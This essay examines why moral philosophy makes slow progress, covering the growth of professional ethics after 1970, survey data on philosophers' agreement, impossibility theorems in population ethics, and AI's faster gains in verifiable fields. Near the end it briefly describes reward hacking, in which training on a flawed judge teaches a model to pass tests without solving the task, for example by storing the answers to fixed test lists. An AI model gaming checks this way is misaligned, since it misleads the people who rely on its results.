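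Anti-realism cannot be the whole explanation for disagreement in philosophy because, as Chalmers observes, it does not explain why philosophers disagree about anti-realism itself. Whether there are moral facts appears to be a question with an answer, even if the answer is that there are none. Yet on the 2020 survey's question about the nature of morality, no theory had the support of even a third of respondents. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a god, which presumably has an answer as well. Something other than a lack of truth must explain these disagreements, perhaps that opponents can easily reject a premise. The same obstacle could explain much of the disagreement in ethics, so that disagreement supports anti-realism less than Mackie thought.

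## What the growth of professional ethics after 1970 produced

Around 1970, the number of people paid to work on ethics began to rise quickly. This growth is the nearest thing to a test of whether moral philosophy progresses slowly because too few people work on it. If that is the reason, a workforce several times as large should have brought noticeably more agreement within a few decades.

### How the field grew

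The Hastings Center, the first research institute for bioethics (the ethics of medicine and biology), opened near New York in 1969, and Georgetown University founded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics two years later. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and the first issue of the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* both came out in 1971. The journal's first volume included Singer's essay on famine and Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion.

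For *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020), Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, analysed some 32,000 articles published in twelve leading English-language journals between 1876 and 2013. A program sorted the articles into 90 topics according to which words tend to appear together, and Weatherson named the topics and grouped them into a dozen fields. The share of articles on ethics rose steadily from about 1925, with no sudden jump in 1970. Weatherson thinks this is mainly because journals such as *Ethics* became more specialised.

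Political philosophy's share, by contrast, fell in every journal except *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, according to *4.10 Social and Political*, a section of Weatherson's book. Work inspired by Rawls did grow rapidly. Many topics took off in the early 1970s, but the entry *2.65 Egalitarianism* describes the rise of distributive justice as the steepest, and by 1977 it made up 3.7 percent of all articles. This growth was outweighed by a decline in writing about Marx, history and culture. One core topic of normative ethics peaked in the 1950s, although Weatherson suspects, in *2.25 Moral Conscience*, that philosophers had only changed their vocabulary.

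These are shares of a total that was growing fast. In the Philosopher's Index, a database of philosophical publications, works with keywords about ethics, morality or politics were about half as common in the 1950s as works on language, knowledge, metaphysics or mind. The ethics, morality and politics group overtook the other in the 1990s. Articles also became longer. *3.6 Weighted Sum of Pages* reports that fewer than one in ten exceeded 20 pages for much of the 1950s and 1960s, but by 2013 the median length was 20 pages.

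The growth of bioethics is easier to see because the field was so new. For *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine*, Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki (2022) asked academics to name the key journals and collected nearly everything substantial that the top seven had published since 1971. The collection has more than 19,400 texts and 64 million words. About 4 percent of the texts date from the 1970s and 41 percent from 2010 or later, so yearly output rose roughly eightfold. Effort probably rose less, because more than a quarter of the texts come from the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which prints many short commentaries on each main article.

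Much of this work was not philosophy. Dranseika, Bystranowski and Żuradzki later analysed four of these journals in *Are Philosophy's Glory Days in Bioethics Over?* and found that only about 4 percent of citations to journals classified by field went to philosophy journals. That share has stayed fairly stable, though, so the amount of philosophical work probably grew along with bioethics.

### An estimate of person-years

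Nobody has counted how many people worked on ethics in each period, but a rough estimate is possible. The organisers of the 2020 PhilPapers survey listed 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries. If a quarter of them work mainly on moral or political philosophy, that is about 1,900. Many bioethicists work outside philosophy departments, for example in medical schools. A researcher who commented on the post by Dranseika and colleagues had contacted 1,000 bioethicists, and 46 percent of the 200 who replied had a doctorate in philosophy. Adding 600 for bioethicists outside philosophy departments gives a total of about 2,500 in 2020.

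The earlier figures are guesses. Suppose there were 100 such people in 1900 and 500 in 1970, with steady growth in between. Suppose also that in the centuries before 1900, five people at a time worked full time on secular ethics, in line with Parfit's view that hardly anyone did.

| Period | Average number at work | Years | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 BC to 1900 | 5 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| 1900 to 1970 | 300 | 70 | 21,000 |
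| 1970 to 2020 | 1,500 | 50 | 75,000 |

On these assumptions, about 69 percent of all work ever done on secular ethics dates from after 1970. But academics also teach and sit on committees. If they spend two-fifths of their time on research, and earlier thinkers spent all of theirs, the share falls to 60 percent.

The total depends heavily on who is counted as working on ethics before 1900. Assuming 100 people at a time instead of five, to include theologians and scholars in China and India, lowers the share since 1970 to 22 percent. That choice doesn't affect the growth in the yearly rate. If the guess for 1970 is about right, five times as many people were working on ethics in 2020 as fifty years earlier.

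### New subjects and distinctions

Ethicists used this time to open up new subjects and to draw distinctions that earlier philosophers had missed. Before 1971, many people on both sides of the abortion debate assumed that whether abortion is permissible depended only on whether a fetus is a person. Thomson granted for the sake of argument that it is, and asked readers to imagine being kidnapped and waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. She argued that they may disconnect, because a right to life does not include a right to use somebody else's body. Opponents answered that most pregnant women, unlike the kidnapped person, had chosen to have sex. This is another case of sophisticated disagreement, in which both sides now have a clearer idea of what they disagree about.

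Work on equality developed in a similar way. In a 1991 lecture, Parfit asked whether people who want to help the worst off care about equality itself, or only think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If equality is good in itself, a disaster that blinded everyone who can see would make things better in one respect, because sighted people would no longer have an advantage over blind people. If benefits to the badly off simply matter more, the disaster wouldn't make things better in any respect. Many philosophers who had called themselves egalitarians discovered that they held the second view.

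Another new subject was population ethics, which includes the question of whether the world is better if more happy people exist. Weatherson uses the name for a broader topic that covers most recent work on consequentialism. It contains 291 articles, with an average publication date of about 1994. According to *2.83 Population Ethics*, nearly all of this work appeared in specialist journals, so readers of general journals would hardly have known it existed.

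The supply of philosophers doesn't fully explain which subjects grew. As *2.69 Feminism* notes, philosophers had written little about equal opportunity before 1970. When affirmative action became a real possibility in the United States, many of them turned out to have strong views on it, and a huge debate followed in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Articles on war peaked in 1985, late in the Cold War. Philosophers could have taken up these questions sooner, but they seem to have done so when politics gave them a reason.

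All this gave philosophers a better understanding of the questions. Agreement was rarer.

### Rules for research on people

The best practical example of agreement is a set of rules for research on human subjects. In 1972, the American press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a commission of eleven members. The commission's Belmont Report, completed in 1978, set out three principles:

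- Respect for persons, which requires researchers to get informed consent and to protect people who can't give it.
- Beneficence, which requires them to keep risks low and to weigh them against the expected benefits.
- Justice, which requires them to choose subjects fairly, and not to use prisoners or poor patients just because they are easy to recruit.

American regulations came to reflect these principles, and ethics committees still use them to decide whether a study may go ahead.

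Professional ethicists had a real part in this. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp wrote much of the report, and another, Stephen Toulmin, worked on the commission's staff. But the main ideas were older than the expansion of professional ethics. The judges at Nuremberg had made voluntary consent the first requirement for experiments on people in 1947, and since 1966 the Public Health Service itself had required committees to review the research it funded. The main change in the 1970s was that a scandal made Congress act.

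The commission also reached agreement without settling which moral theory was correct. In *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981), Toulmin recalled that the members, who had very different religious and professional backgrounds, usually agreed about particular kinds of research but gave different reasons. A utilitarian may want informed consent because it prevents harm, and a Kantian because it respects people's choices, but both can vote for the same consent form. Bioethicists still argue about whether a short list of principles is the right framework. Dranseika and colleagues found that this debate was one of the six bioethics topics most closely tied to philosophy, and that it has become slightly more prominent over time.

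### Where philosophers agree

The 2020 PhilPapers survey covered several practical questions as well as theoretical ones. The table shows the two most popular positions on each and Chalmers's α score for agreement among people who took a side (0 is chance and 1 is unanimity).

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | 0.52 |
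| Turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one | Turn it, 63% | Don't turn it, 13% | 0.43 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | 0.38 |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 20% | 0.29 |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 0.19 |
| Moral realism | Realism, 62% | Anti-realism, 26% | 0.17 |
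| The three main normative theories | Only virtue ethics, 25% | Only consequentialism, 21% | 0.01 |
| Eating meat | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, 45% | 0.00 |

In survey responses, philosophers agree more on average about practical ethical questions than about theoretical ones, but levels of agreement on the two kinds of question overlap a lot. For example, philosophers are more divided about eating meat than about moral realism. No similar survey exists from 1970, so nobody can say how much of the agreement is new.

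Shared politics could explain much of the agreement on abortion and capital punishment. Britain suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965 and legalised most abortions in 1967, before the new generation of ethicists had written much about either. Among philosophers, thinking abortion permissible has a correlation of −0.65 with believing in God. 53 percent of respondents favoured socialism and 30 percent favoured capitalism. Academics in neighbouring fields seem to lean the same way. *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* used language models to classify about 600,000 abstracts and found that roughly 90 percent of the politically relevant articles leaned left. If people with these politics tend to become academics, most philosophers would oppose capital punishment even if no ethicist had written about it.

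The best evidence here that more thinking changes minds comes from views on eating meat, where philosophers differ from colleagues who presumably share most of their politics. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors in five American states. Among ethicists, 60 percent rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other departments. Ethics may attract people who already worry about animals, but Singer and others have published arguments against eating meat since the 1970s, and it would be surprising if these had not persuaded some philosophers.

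The case of eating meat also shows a problem with using agreement to measure progress. If 19 percent of philosophers had objected to it at first, as among other professors, their α score would have been about 0.38. As more of them changed their minds, the score would have fallen to 0 at an even split and risen again only if the shift continued. A field moving from one consensus to another has to pass through a period of maximum disagreement, and a survey taken then can't show whether the field will reach the new consensus. There is some reason to doubt that philosophers will reach one against eating meat, since 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics, who have presumably thought about the question most, objected to it in 2020, hardly more than the 45 percent of all respondents.

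The trolley cases are less encouraging. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, so nearly all the work on it belongs to the period of expansion. In 2009, 90 percent of surveyed philosophers who took a side said they would turn the trolley. In comparable departments in 2020, the figure was 85 percent. A change in the questionnaire may explain most or all of this fall, since the 2020 survey added the footbridge case. Among respondents who took a side, about 78 percent of those who saw the footbridge case first said they would turn the trolley, compared with 89 percent of those who saw the trolley case first, which is almost the same as in 2009. After half a century of work on these cases, the order of the two questions still affected philosophers' answers more than eleven years of further discussion did.

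### Diminishing returns

The expansion might have produced little agreement because each additional ethicist achieved less than the ones before. This happens even in fields with reliable methods. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some output by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The economists estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

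If the same were true of ethics, an ethicist in 2020 would have achieved about one-fourteenth as much as one in 1970, since 2^(50/13) is roughly 14. Five times as many ethicists would have made about a third as much progress per year, and doubling the 1970 pace would have taken nearly 30 times as many ethicists. Defenders of the labour diagnosis can therefore say that the expansion was too small to show much, but that gives them less reason to expect much from modest increases in labour. The comparison with computer chips is also generous to ethics, because ethicists have no record of steadily growing agreement similar to chip designers' repeated doubling of the number of transistors.

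Classic works may also be harder to replace in large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects and compared each subject at different sizes. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received about 9 percent of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 percent when it produced 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who can't keep up with new work rely on papers everyone already knows, so new ideas rarely get enough attention to displace old ones.

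Ethics shows some of the same signs. Its most famous papers on abortion, famine and equality are mostly decades old, and one commenter on the post by Dranseika and colleagues thought the classic debates about abortion and the end of life were more or less over. However, the seven bioethics journals together publish only about 700 texts a year, far fewer than the engineers do, so having too much to read is probably not the main cause. Thomson and Singer may have found the best simple arguments first, leaving their successors with smaller points to make.

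Academic careers also push ethicists towards those smaller points. A young philosopher who needs a permanent job can publish a reply to another reply within a year, but would be unwise to spend ten years trying to settle whether utilitarianism is true. Simon Knutsson, who writes about population ethics, thinks that people who publish on the subject tend to be those who find it unsolved. Anyone who considers a question closed has little reason to write about it, so the literature may look more divided than informed opinion is.

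Defenders of the labour diagnosis could argue that most of the 75,000 person-years went into narrow questions and that the fundamental ones have still received too little work. This is partly right, but normative ethics was the third most common specialism among respondents to the 2020 survey, so the major theories have hardly been neglected.

They could also say that fifty years is too short, as it would have been for physics before Galileo. But a moral theory that was slowly winning should at least be gaining supporters. At half a percentage point a year, its share of philosophers would have risen by more than five points between the two surveys. In comparable departments, the share who chose only deontology fell from 26 to 23 percent and the share who chose only consequentialism from 24 to 21, while virtue ethics stayed at 18. The change in the survey's form may account for the falls,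 but none of the three shows any sign of pulling ahead.

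## Impossibility theorems in population ethics as progress that removes options

Ethicists have produced a few permanent results since 1970. The best known are mathematical proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Governments face such comparisons whenever a policy affects how many people will be born. The proofs show that certain attractive beliefs about these comparisons cannot all be true. Philosophers with opposed theories accept the proofs but disagree about which belief to give up.

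### The mere addition paradox

Much of the field grew out of a puzzle in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a number measures how well each person's whole life goes. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than not existing. The worlds below are close to those in Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008).

| World | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
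|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 100, and 99 million others at 1 | 199 million | 1.99 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is A with 99 million extra people, all of whom have lives worth living. Nobody loses anything, so A+ does not seem worse than A. In Z, the original million are much worse off than in A+, but everyone else is better off, the total and the average are higher, and there is no inequality. Z therefore seems better than A+. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A, which means that a hundred million lives barely worth living would be better than a million excellent ones.

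The same reasoning works for a starting population of any size. In Parfit's version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion and hoped to find a theory, which he named Theory X, that would avoid it without other unacceptable implications.

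### A short theorem

In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng showed that no theory could avoid it without giving up something else. As Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, summarise his result, any plausible ranking of populations either implies the repugnant conclusion or violates one of two other conditions. With the assumption of transitivity written out, these four claims are inconsistent:

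- Mere addition. If we add people with lives worth living and affect nobody else, the new population is at least as good as the old one.
- Non-anti-egalitarianism. If two populations are the same size, and one has a higher total and a more equal distribution, that one is better.
- Transitivity. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A.
- Avoiding the repugnant conclusion. There is some population of excellent lives such that no number of lives barely worth living would be better.

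To prove this, take any population A of n people with high welfare h. Let z be a positive welfare level as close to zero as you like, and let e be a level between zero and z.

1. Add m people at level e to make A+, where m is greater than n(h − z)/(z − e). By mere addition, A+ is at least as good as A.
2. With that many extra people, the average welfare in A+ is below z. Let Z contain the same number of people as A+, all at level z. Z has a higher total and is more equal, so by non-anti-egalitarianism it is better than A+.
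3. By transitivity, Z is better than A. Since A could be any population of excellent lives and z could be any level above zero, this is the repugnant conclusion.

In the table, h is 100, z is 3 and e is 1, so any number of extra people above 48.5 million would be enough. If z were 0.1 and e were 0.05, two billion would be enough.

Some people reject mere addition because they think a change can't make the world better unless it benefits somebody who would exist anyway. Huemer therefore changes the example to what he calls "benign addition", in which the original million rise from 100 to 101 when the others are added. Anyone who ignores the extra people must now prefer A+, because everyone who exists in both worlds gains.

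Huemer also notes that this kind of argument can put Z above A whenever Z has even a slightly higher total. For example, 100 million people at 1.01 have a total of 101 million, only 1 percent more than A. The first step towards that world is to raise the original people to 100.001 and add 99 million others at 0.001. The total is then about 100.1 million, so equalising welfare and raising it slightly brings everyone to 1.01. Someone who accepts every step is very close to the total view, on which a population is better whenever its total welfare is higher.

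### Arrhenius's stronger theorem

Since Huemer and some others accept the repugnant conclusion, a theorem that relies on avoiding it does not trouble them. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking based only on welfare that satisfies three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, then gave a theorem with weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. In plain words, they are:

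- Egalitarian dominance. A population in which everyone has the same welfare is better than another population of the same size if its members are all better off than everyone in the other.
- Non-elitism. Lowering one person slightly, say from 100 to 99, is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to 99 too.
- General non-extreme priority. It is acceptable to deny one person a slight gain, even someone who is very badly off, if this lifts enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
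- Weak non-sadism. There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living.
- Weak quality addition. There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible lives, such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The last condition matters most, because it replaces the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion. People who accept that conclusion may still want to keep this condition if they give suffering more weight than happiness. The total view violates the condition. A million people at welfare level 100 total 100 million. A million people in agony at −100, together with 201 million people at 1, total 101 million, so the total view ranks the second population higher. Arrhenius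 calls this result the very repugnant conclusion.

The proof combines many small trade-offs. Non-elitism, for example, allows one person to drop from 100 to 99 when enough others benefit. By repeating this step, Arrhenius shows that a million people at 100 may all drop to 2 if enough people rise from 1 to 2. This works only if a finite number of small steps connects any two welfare levels, an assumption that Thomas (2016) highlights in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s impossibility theorems*. Someone could deny it by holding that excellent lives contain a good so valuable that no number of lesser goods can match it. But similar theorems replace small differences in welfare with small differences in probability, and these apply to this view too, since real choices always involve some uncertainty.

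### What the proofs settle

A person can accept or reject each of the four claims in Ng's theorem, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The proof rules out the one in which all four are true. Arrhenius's theorem likewise rules out one of the 32 combinations of its five conditions. This is progress, because people who accepted all the claims in either theorem now know that at least one of those claims is false, although the proofs don't show which.

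If at least one of four claims must be false, a person's doubts about them must add up to at least 100 percent. Someone who had been 95 percent sure of each claim had doubts adding up to only 20 percent, and must now add at least 80 percentage points. They could consistently spread the extra doubt evenly, ending up 75 percent sure of each claim, or put all of it on mere addition. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says that choosing a theory in this field seems to be "a choice of which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

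The theorems are not quite universally accepted. Hyde, in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, disputes Arrhenius's result of 2000 and hopes that this leaves room for the theory Parfit was looking for. Thomas corrected an apparent problem in the theorem Arrhenius favours and found that the results hold under weaker versions of some of Arrhenius's conditions. Such disputes are easier to settle than most in ethics, because the critic has to point to a particular step, and a computer can check a proof once somebody has formalised it.

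### The exits and their prices

Anyone who accepts Ng's proof has to give up at least one of the four claims. Supporters of the total view accept the repugnant conclusion. Huemer thinks this conclusion is easier to accept than it seems, because the intuition against Z is unreliable. When people compare A with Z, they may imagine living in each world and prefer A, which leaves out the vast number of extra people who get to live in Z. People also struggle to imagine large numbers, so a billion years feels much like a million. These are good reasons for doubting the intuition, but mere addition and non-anti-egalitarianism also apply to populations of any size, and people's intuitions about those principles may be unreliable too.

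The average view, on which a population is better if its average welfare is higher, ranks A above Z. But it also makes adding people bad whenever their welfare is below the average. Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 100. If we add 1,000 people in agony at −100, the average falls to 99.8. If we instead add a million people with good lives at 50, it falls to 75. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the people in agony, an implication philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

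The average view also has implications much like the one it was meant to avoid. Spears and Budolfson argue that every candidate ranking has some repugnant conclusion. Suppose a billion people have already lived, all at welfare 1. Adding a million people at 100 brings the average for everyone who ever lives to about 1.10. Adding 100 million people at 3 brings it to about 1.18, so the average view favours adding the much larger group, whose lives are barely worth living.

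Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*, discusses critical-level views as another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. On these views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a critical level. If that level is 10, each person contributes their welfare minus 10. World A then scores 90 million and Z scores −700 million, so A is far better. But adding 10 million people at 5, whose lives are worth living, scores −50 million. Adding 400,000 people in agony at −100 scores −44 million, so on this view it is again better to add the people in agony.

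One compromise is to let each extra person count for less as the population grows. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga studied a large class of such views and proved that, given a mild assumption about very large populations, any that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one. But *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) presents a ranking that avoids both and keeps the standard axioms of population economics. By Ng's theorem, this ranking, like any other that avoids the repugnant conclusion, must give up mere addition, non-anti-egalitarianism or transitivity.

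Some people would prefer to compare two outcomes only by how they affect those who exist in both. Many seem to think this way in practice. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, observes that when economists assess a road safety project, they count the lives it saves, but never the children whom the survivors will later have. However, comparisons of this kind can go round in a circle. Larry Temkin gave an example with three possible people in 1987, and the following case works in a similar way:

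- In world 1, Ann has welfare 20 and Bob has 10.
- In world 2, Bob has 20 and Cara has 10.
- In world 3, Cara has 20 and Ann has 10.

In Temkin's example, Bob is the only person in both worlds 1 and 2, and he is better off in world 2. Cara is better off in world 3 than in world 2, and Ann is better off in world 1 than in world 3. Each world is therefore worse than another. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) points out that each comparison depends on a single person's welfare and proves a new impossibility result for principles of this type.

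Temkin and Stuart Rachels accept circles like this one and give up transitivity. They can say that A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. The usual objection is that someone with these preferences would pay a dollar to exchange A for A+, another to exchange A+ for Z, and a third to get A back, and could lose money this way without limit. Such a person would also have trouble choosing among the three worlds, because another world would be better than whichever one they picked.

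It is less drastic to say that some populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If A+ and A are incomparable, the argument no longer shows that Z is better than A, but it still shows that A isn't better than Z. If A were better than Z, and Z is better than A+, then A would be better than A+, not incomparable with it. People who take this view must therefore give up the judgement that a world of excellent lives is better than a larger world of drab ones, which is what led most of them to look for an alternative. It is also harder to call A and A+ incomparable in Huemer's version, where the original people gain.

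Parfit gave a similar response in a 2016 paper, near the end of his career. The paper sets out an argument that starts from a very good population and moves down in small steps. At each step everyone's life is slightly worse, but there are so many more people that the new population is supposedly better. He thought the steps would eventually reach lives barely worth living. To avoid ranking that last population above the first, he proposed that comparisons between populations are often imprecise, so not every step is an improvement.

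Broome shows that the argument is invalid. Parfit's premise was that for every population, some larger population with slightly lower welfare would be better. But the drops in welfare could keep shrinking, for example from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25, so that welfare never falls below 50. Every population in the series would be better than the one before, but none would have lives barely worth living. Parfit therefore did not need imprecision to escape this argument.

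Other philosophers had noticed the gap and filled it with a stronger premise, that enough extra people can always make up for a reduction of some fixed size. If that size is one point, 97 steps lead from 100 to 3. Broome replies that this premise differs from Parfit's only in the order of "for every" and "there is", and that intuition can't reliably distinguish the two. In his view, Parfit's argument sent population ethics in an unproductive direction. Broome's criticism doesn't affect Ng's theorem, because that proof reaches Z in two moves, without a series.

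### The 2021 statement

In April 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Ng, Broome, Greaves and Ord, published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that the impossibility theorems give no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other features of a theory may prove decisive. They thought avoiding the repugnant conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research, though they did not endorse the conclusion itself.

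This looks like convergence, and the theorems probably contributed to it. When Parfit published the paradox in 1984, it was reasonable to hope that somebody would find a theory that avoided the repugnant conclusion without giving up much else. Each theorem made that hope less reasonable. One argument in the statement is that the theorems are strong evidence that the conclusion is true. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, emphasise formal proofs that avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting some other principle. Parfit also moved a little in this direction. In a 2017 paper, he described some of his earlier reasoning as a mistake, because "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

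There are good reasons not to read too much into the statement. The signatories reached it by different routes, and only some of these depend on the theorems. Some signatories distrust intuitions about huge numbers. Others doubt that the meaning of "a life worth living" is clear enough, or think that what a theory implies about realistic choices matters more than what it implies about imaginary ones. Each signatory endorsed at least one of the arguments, and some rejected others. They agreed to remove a requirement, which is much easier than agreeing on a theory.

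The signatories were also not a representative sample. Several worked for organisations connected with effective altruism, and Arrhenius, who proved the strongest theorems discussed here, was not among them. Nobody surveyed the field, so a different group might have collected as many signatures for the opposite view. Two years later, Francis (2023) still began *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion* by saying that most people find the conclusion very difficult to believe. The paper then gave another argument for it, from minimal principles about what is good for a single person and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall.

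Knutsson disagrees more fundamentally: he denies that population ethics is especially difficult, and thinks philosophers published largely correct answers long ago. If he is right, philosophers failed to accept those answers rather than to find them, and much of the later work was unnecessary. But he would still have to reject one of the conditions in each valid theorem, and most philosophers would want to know why his choice is easier to accept than theirs.

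### Whether the theorems support the labour diagnosis

Defenders of the labour diagnosis can point out how quickly these results came once people worked on the subject. Ng's theorem appeared five years after *Reasons and Persons*, and about ten years later Arrhenius had theorems with much weaker assumptions. The effort was small, judging by Weatherson's count of 291 articles on a broader topic that includes population ethics. If the labour diagnosis is right, progress should come soonest on neglected questions, and this was one. Such proofs also address Thornley's worry that philosophers can't rely on earlier work, since anyone can use Ng's theorem without repeating the research that led to it. A larger workforce, perhaps including AI systems, could probably find many more such theorems.

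The same record fits equally well with the view that ethics lacks a method. If philosophers agree only where a proof or a plain fact can settle the matter, we would expect them to accept Ng's theorem and go on disagreeing about mere addition, as they have. The theorems succeeded because mathematics already had a method for proving them. Choosing between the conditions still depends on basic intuitions, for which no similar method exists.

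The theorems also limit what extra labour can achieve. No amount of work will produce a theory that satisfies all of Ng's conditions, something philosophers could still hope for before 1989. Further theorems need not favour one side either. Ng's result made it harder to reject the repugnant conclusion, and Arrhenius's made it harder to defend the total view, whose supporters must also accept the very repugnant conclusion. If every theory has a proven flaw, its opponents can always cite that flaw, and its supporters can reply that the alternatives are flawed too.

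Some philosophers draw a more drastic lesson. *Impossible Ethics* (Moberger 2024) quotes Jeff McMahan, who thinks problems in population ethics pose the greatest challenge to moral realism. Arrhenius raises a different worry, that perhaps no moral theory can be justified if our most carefully examined moral beliefs contradict one another. If either worry were correct, further labour spent searching for a true theory would be wasted.

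Moberger thinks both arguments fail. He agrees that we would start to distrust arithmetic in general if 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 turned out to be inconsistent. But beliefs can be inconsistent as a group and still be reliable one by one. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, the belief that a given ticket will lose is almost certainly true, even though one such belief must be false. The comparison is less reassuring when there are only five conditions, because the doubts about them must add up to at least 100 percent, an average of at least 20 percent each. That is a serious loss of confidence in the conditions, but it is far from a reason to abandon moral beliefs in general. Moberger also notes that one condition may rest on weaker grounds than the others, in which case people can reject it without losing confidence in the rest.

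More labour could help identify that condition. For example, if Huemer is right that people reject Z partly because they can't imagine large numbers, psychologists could test whether the intuition weakens when people understand the numbers better. Such evidence could give people who accept the same theorem a common reason to doubt the same condition, though it wouldn't prove the repugnant conclusion.

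## Why AI speeds up mathematics and code more than subjects without automatic checking

Philosophers accept the impossibility theorems in population ethics because anyone can check a proof. AI developers exploit the same feature of mathematics on a much larger scale. AI has advanced fastest in subjects that have a verifier, a quick and reliable way to check whether a proposed answer is correct. Examples include proof checkers, which are programs that go through a proof step by step, and tests that software must pass. Ethics has nothing similar for its central questions, so AI reasoning that settles hard problems in mathematics may settle few in ethics.

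### How a verifier helps

Developers use verifiers to train models, the programs at the core of AI systems. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the verifier marks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use a common version of the calculation, which compares each attempt's mark with the average for its group:

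Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Here Rᵢ is the mark for attempt i, R̄ is the average mark, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages attempts like that one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, and two pass and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.125, so Aᵢ is 0.875 for each pass and −0.125 for each failure. If all 16 fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A proof checker or a set of tests can mark the attempts without anyone knowing a solution beforehand.

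Verifiers also help after training, because they make it possible to get reliable answers from a model that is nearly always wrong. If 2 percent of a model's attempts at a hard problem are correct, 200 independent attempts have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one correct answer, which a perfect verifier will find.

The same model is of little use with an unreliable judge. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 attempts are correct, and the judge passes 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The judge then passes 16 of the 20 correct answers and 196 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 7.5 percent of the answers that pass are correct.

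Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If five such judges err independently and an answer has to pass all of them, about 95 percent of the accepted answers are correct, though the judges also reject two-thirds of the correct answers. If all five make the same mistakes, the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at 7.5 percent, the same as with one judge.

In training, a judge's blind spots do more damage than its random errors. A judge that errs at random still pushes the model towards correct answers over many rounds, because correct answers pass more often. But if a judge always passes the same kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, and scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen with code too. If the tests for a sorting program use the same ten lists every time, a program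 that just stores the ten results will pass without being able to sort.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that one of its systems had solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Hill emphasises in *A Google AI cracked math problems open for 56 years* that a machine had verified every proof. If a system had produced a plausible argument for all 353 Erdős problems and there were no checker, mathematicians would have had to read every argument to find the nine correct ones.

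On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read them all, so being able to check many of the proofs by computer makes a large difference.

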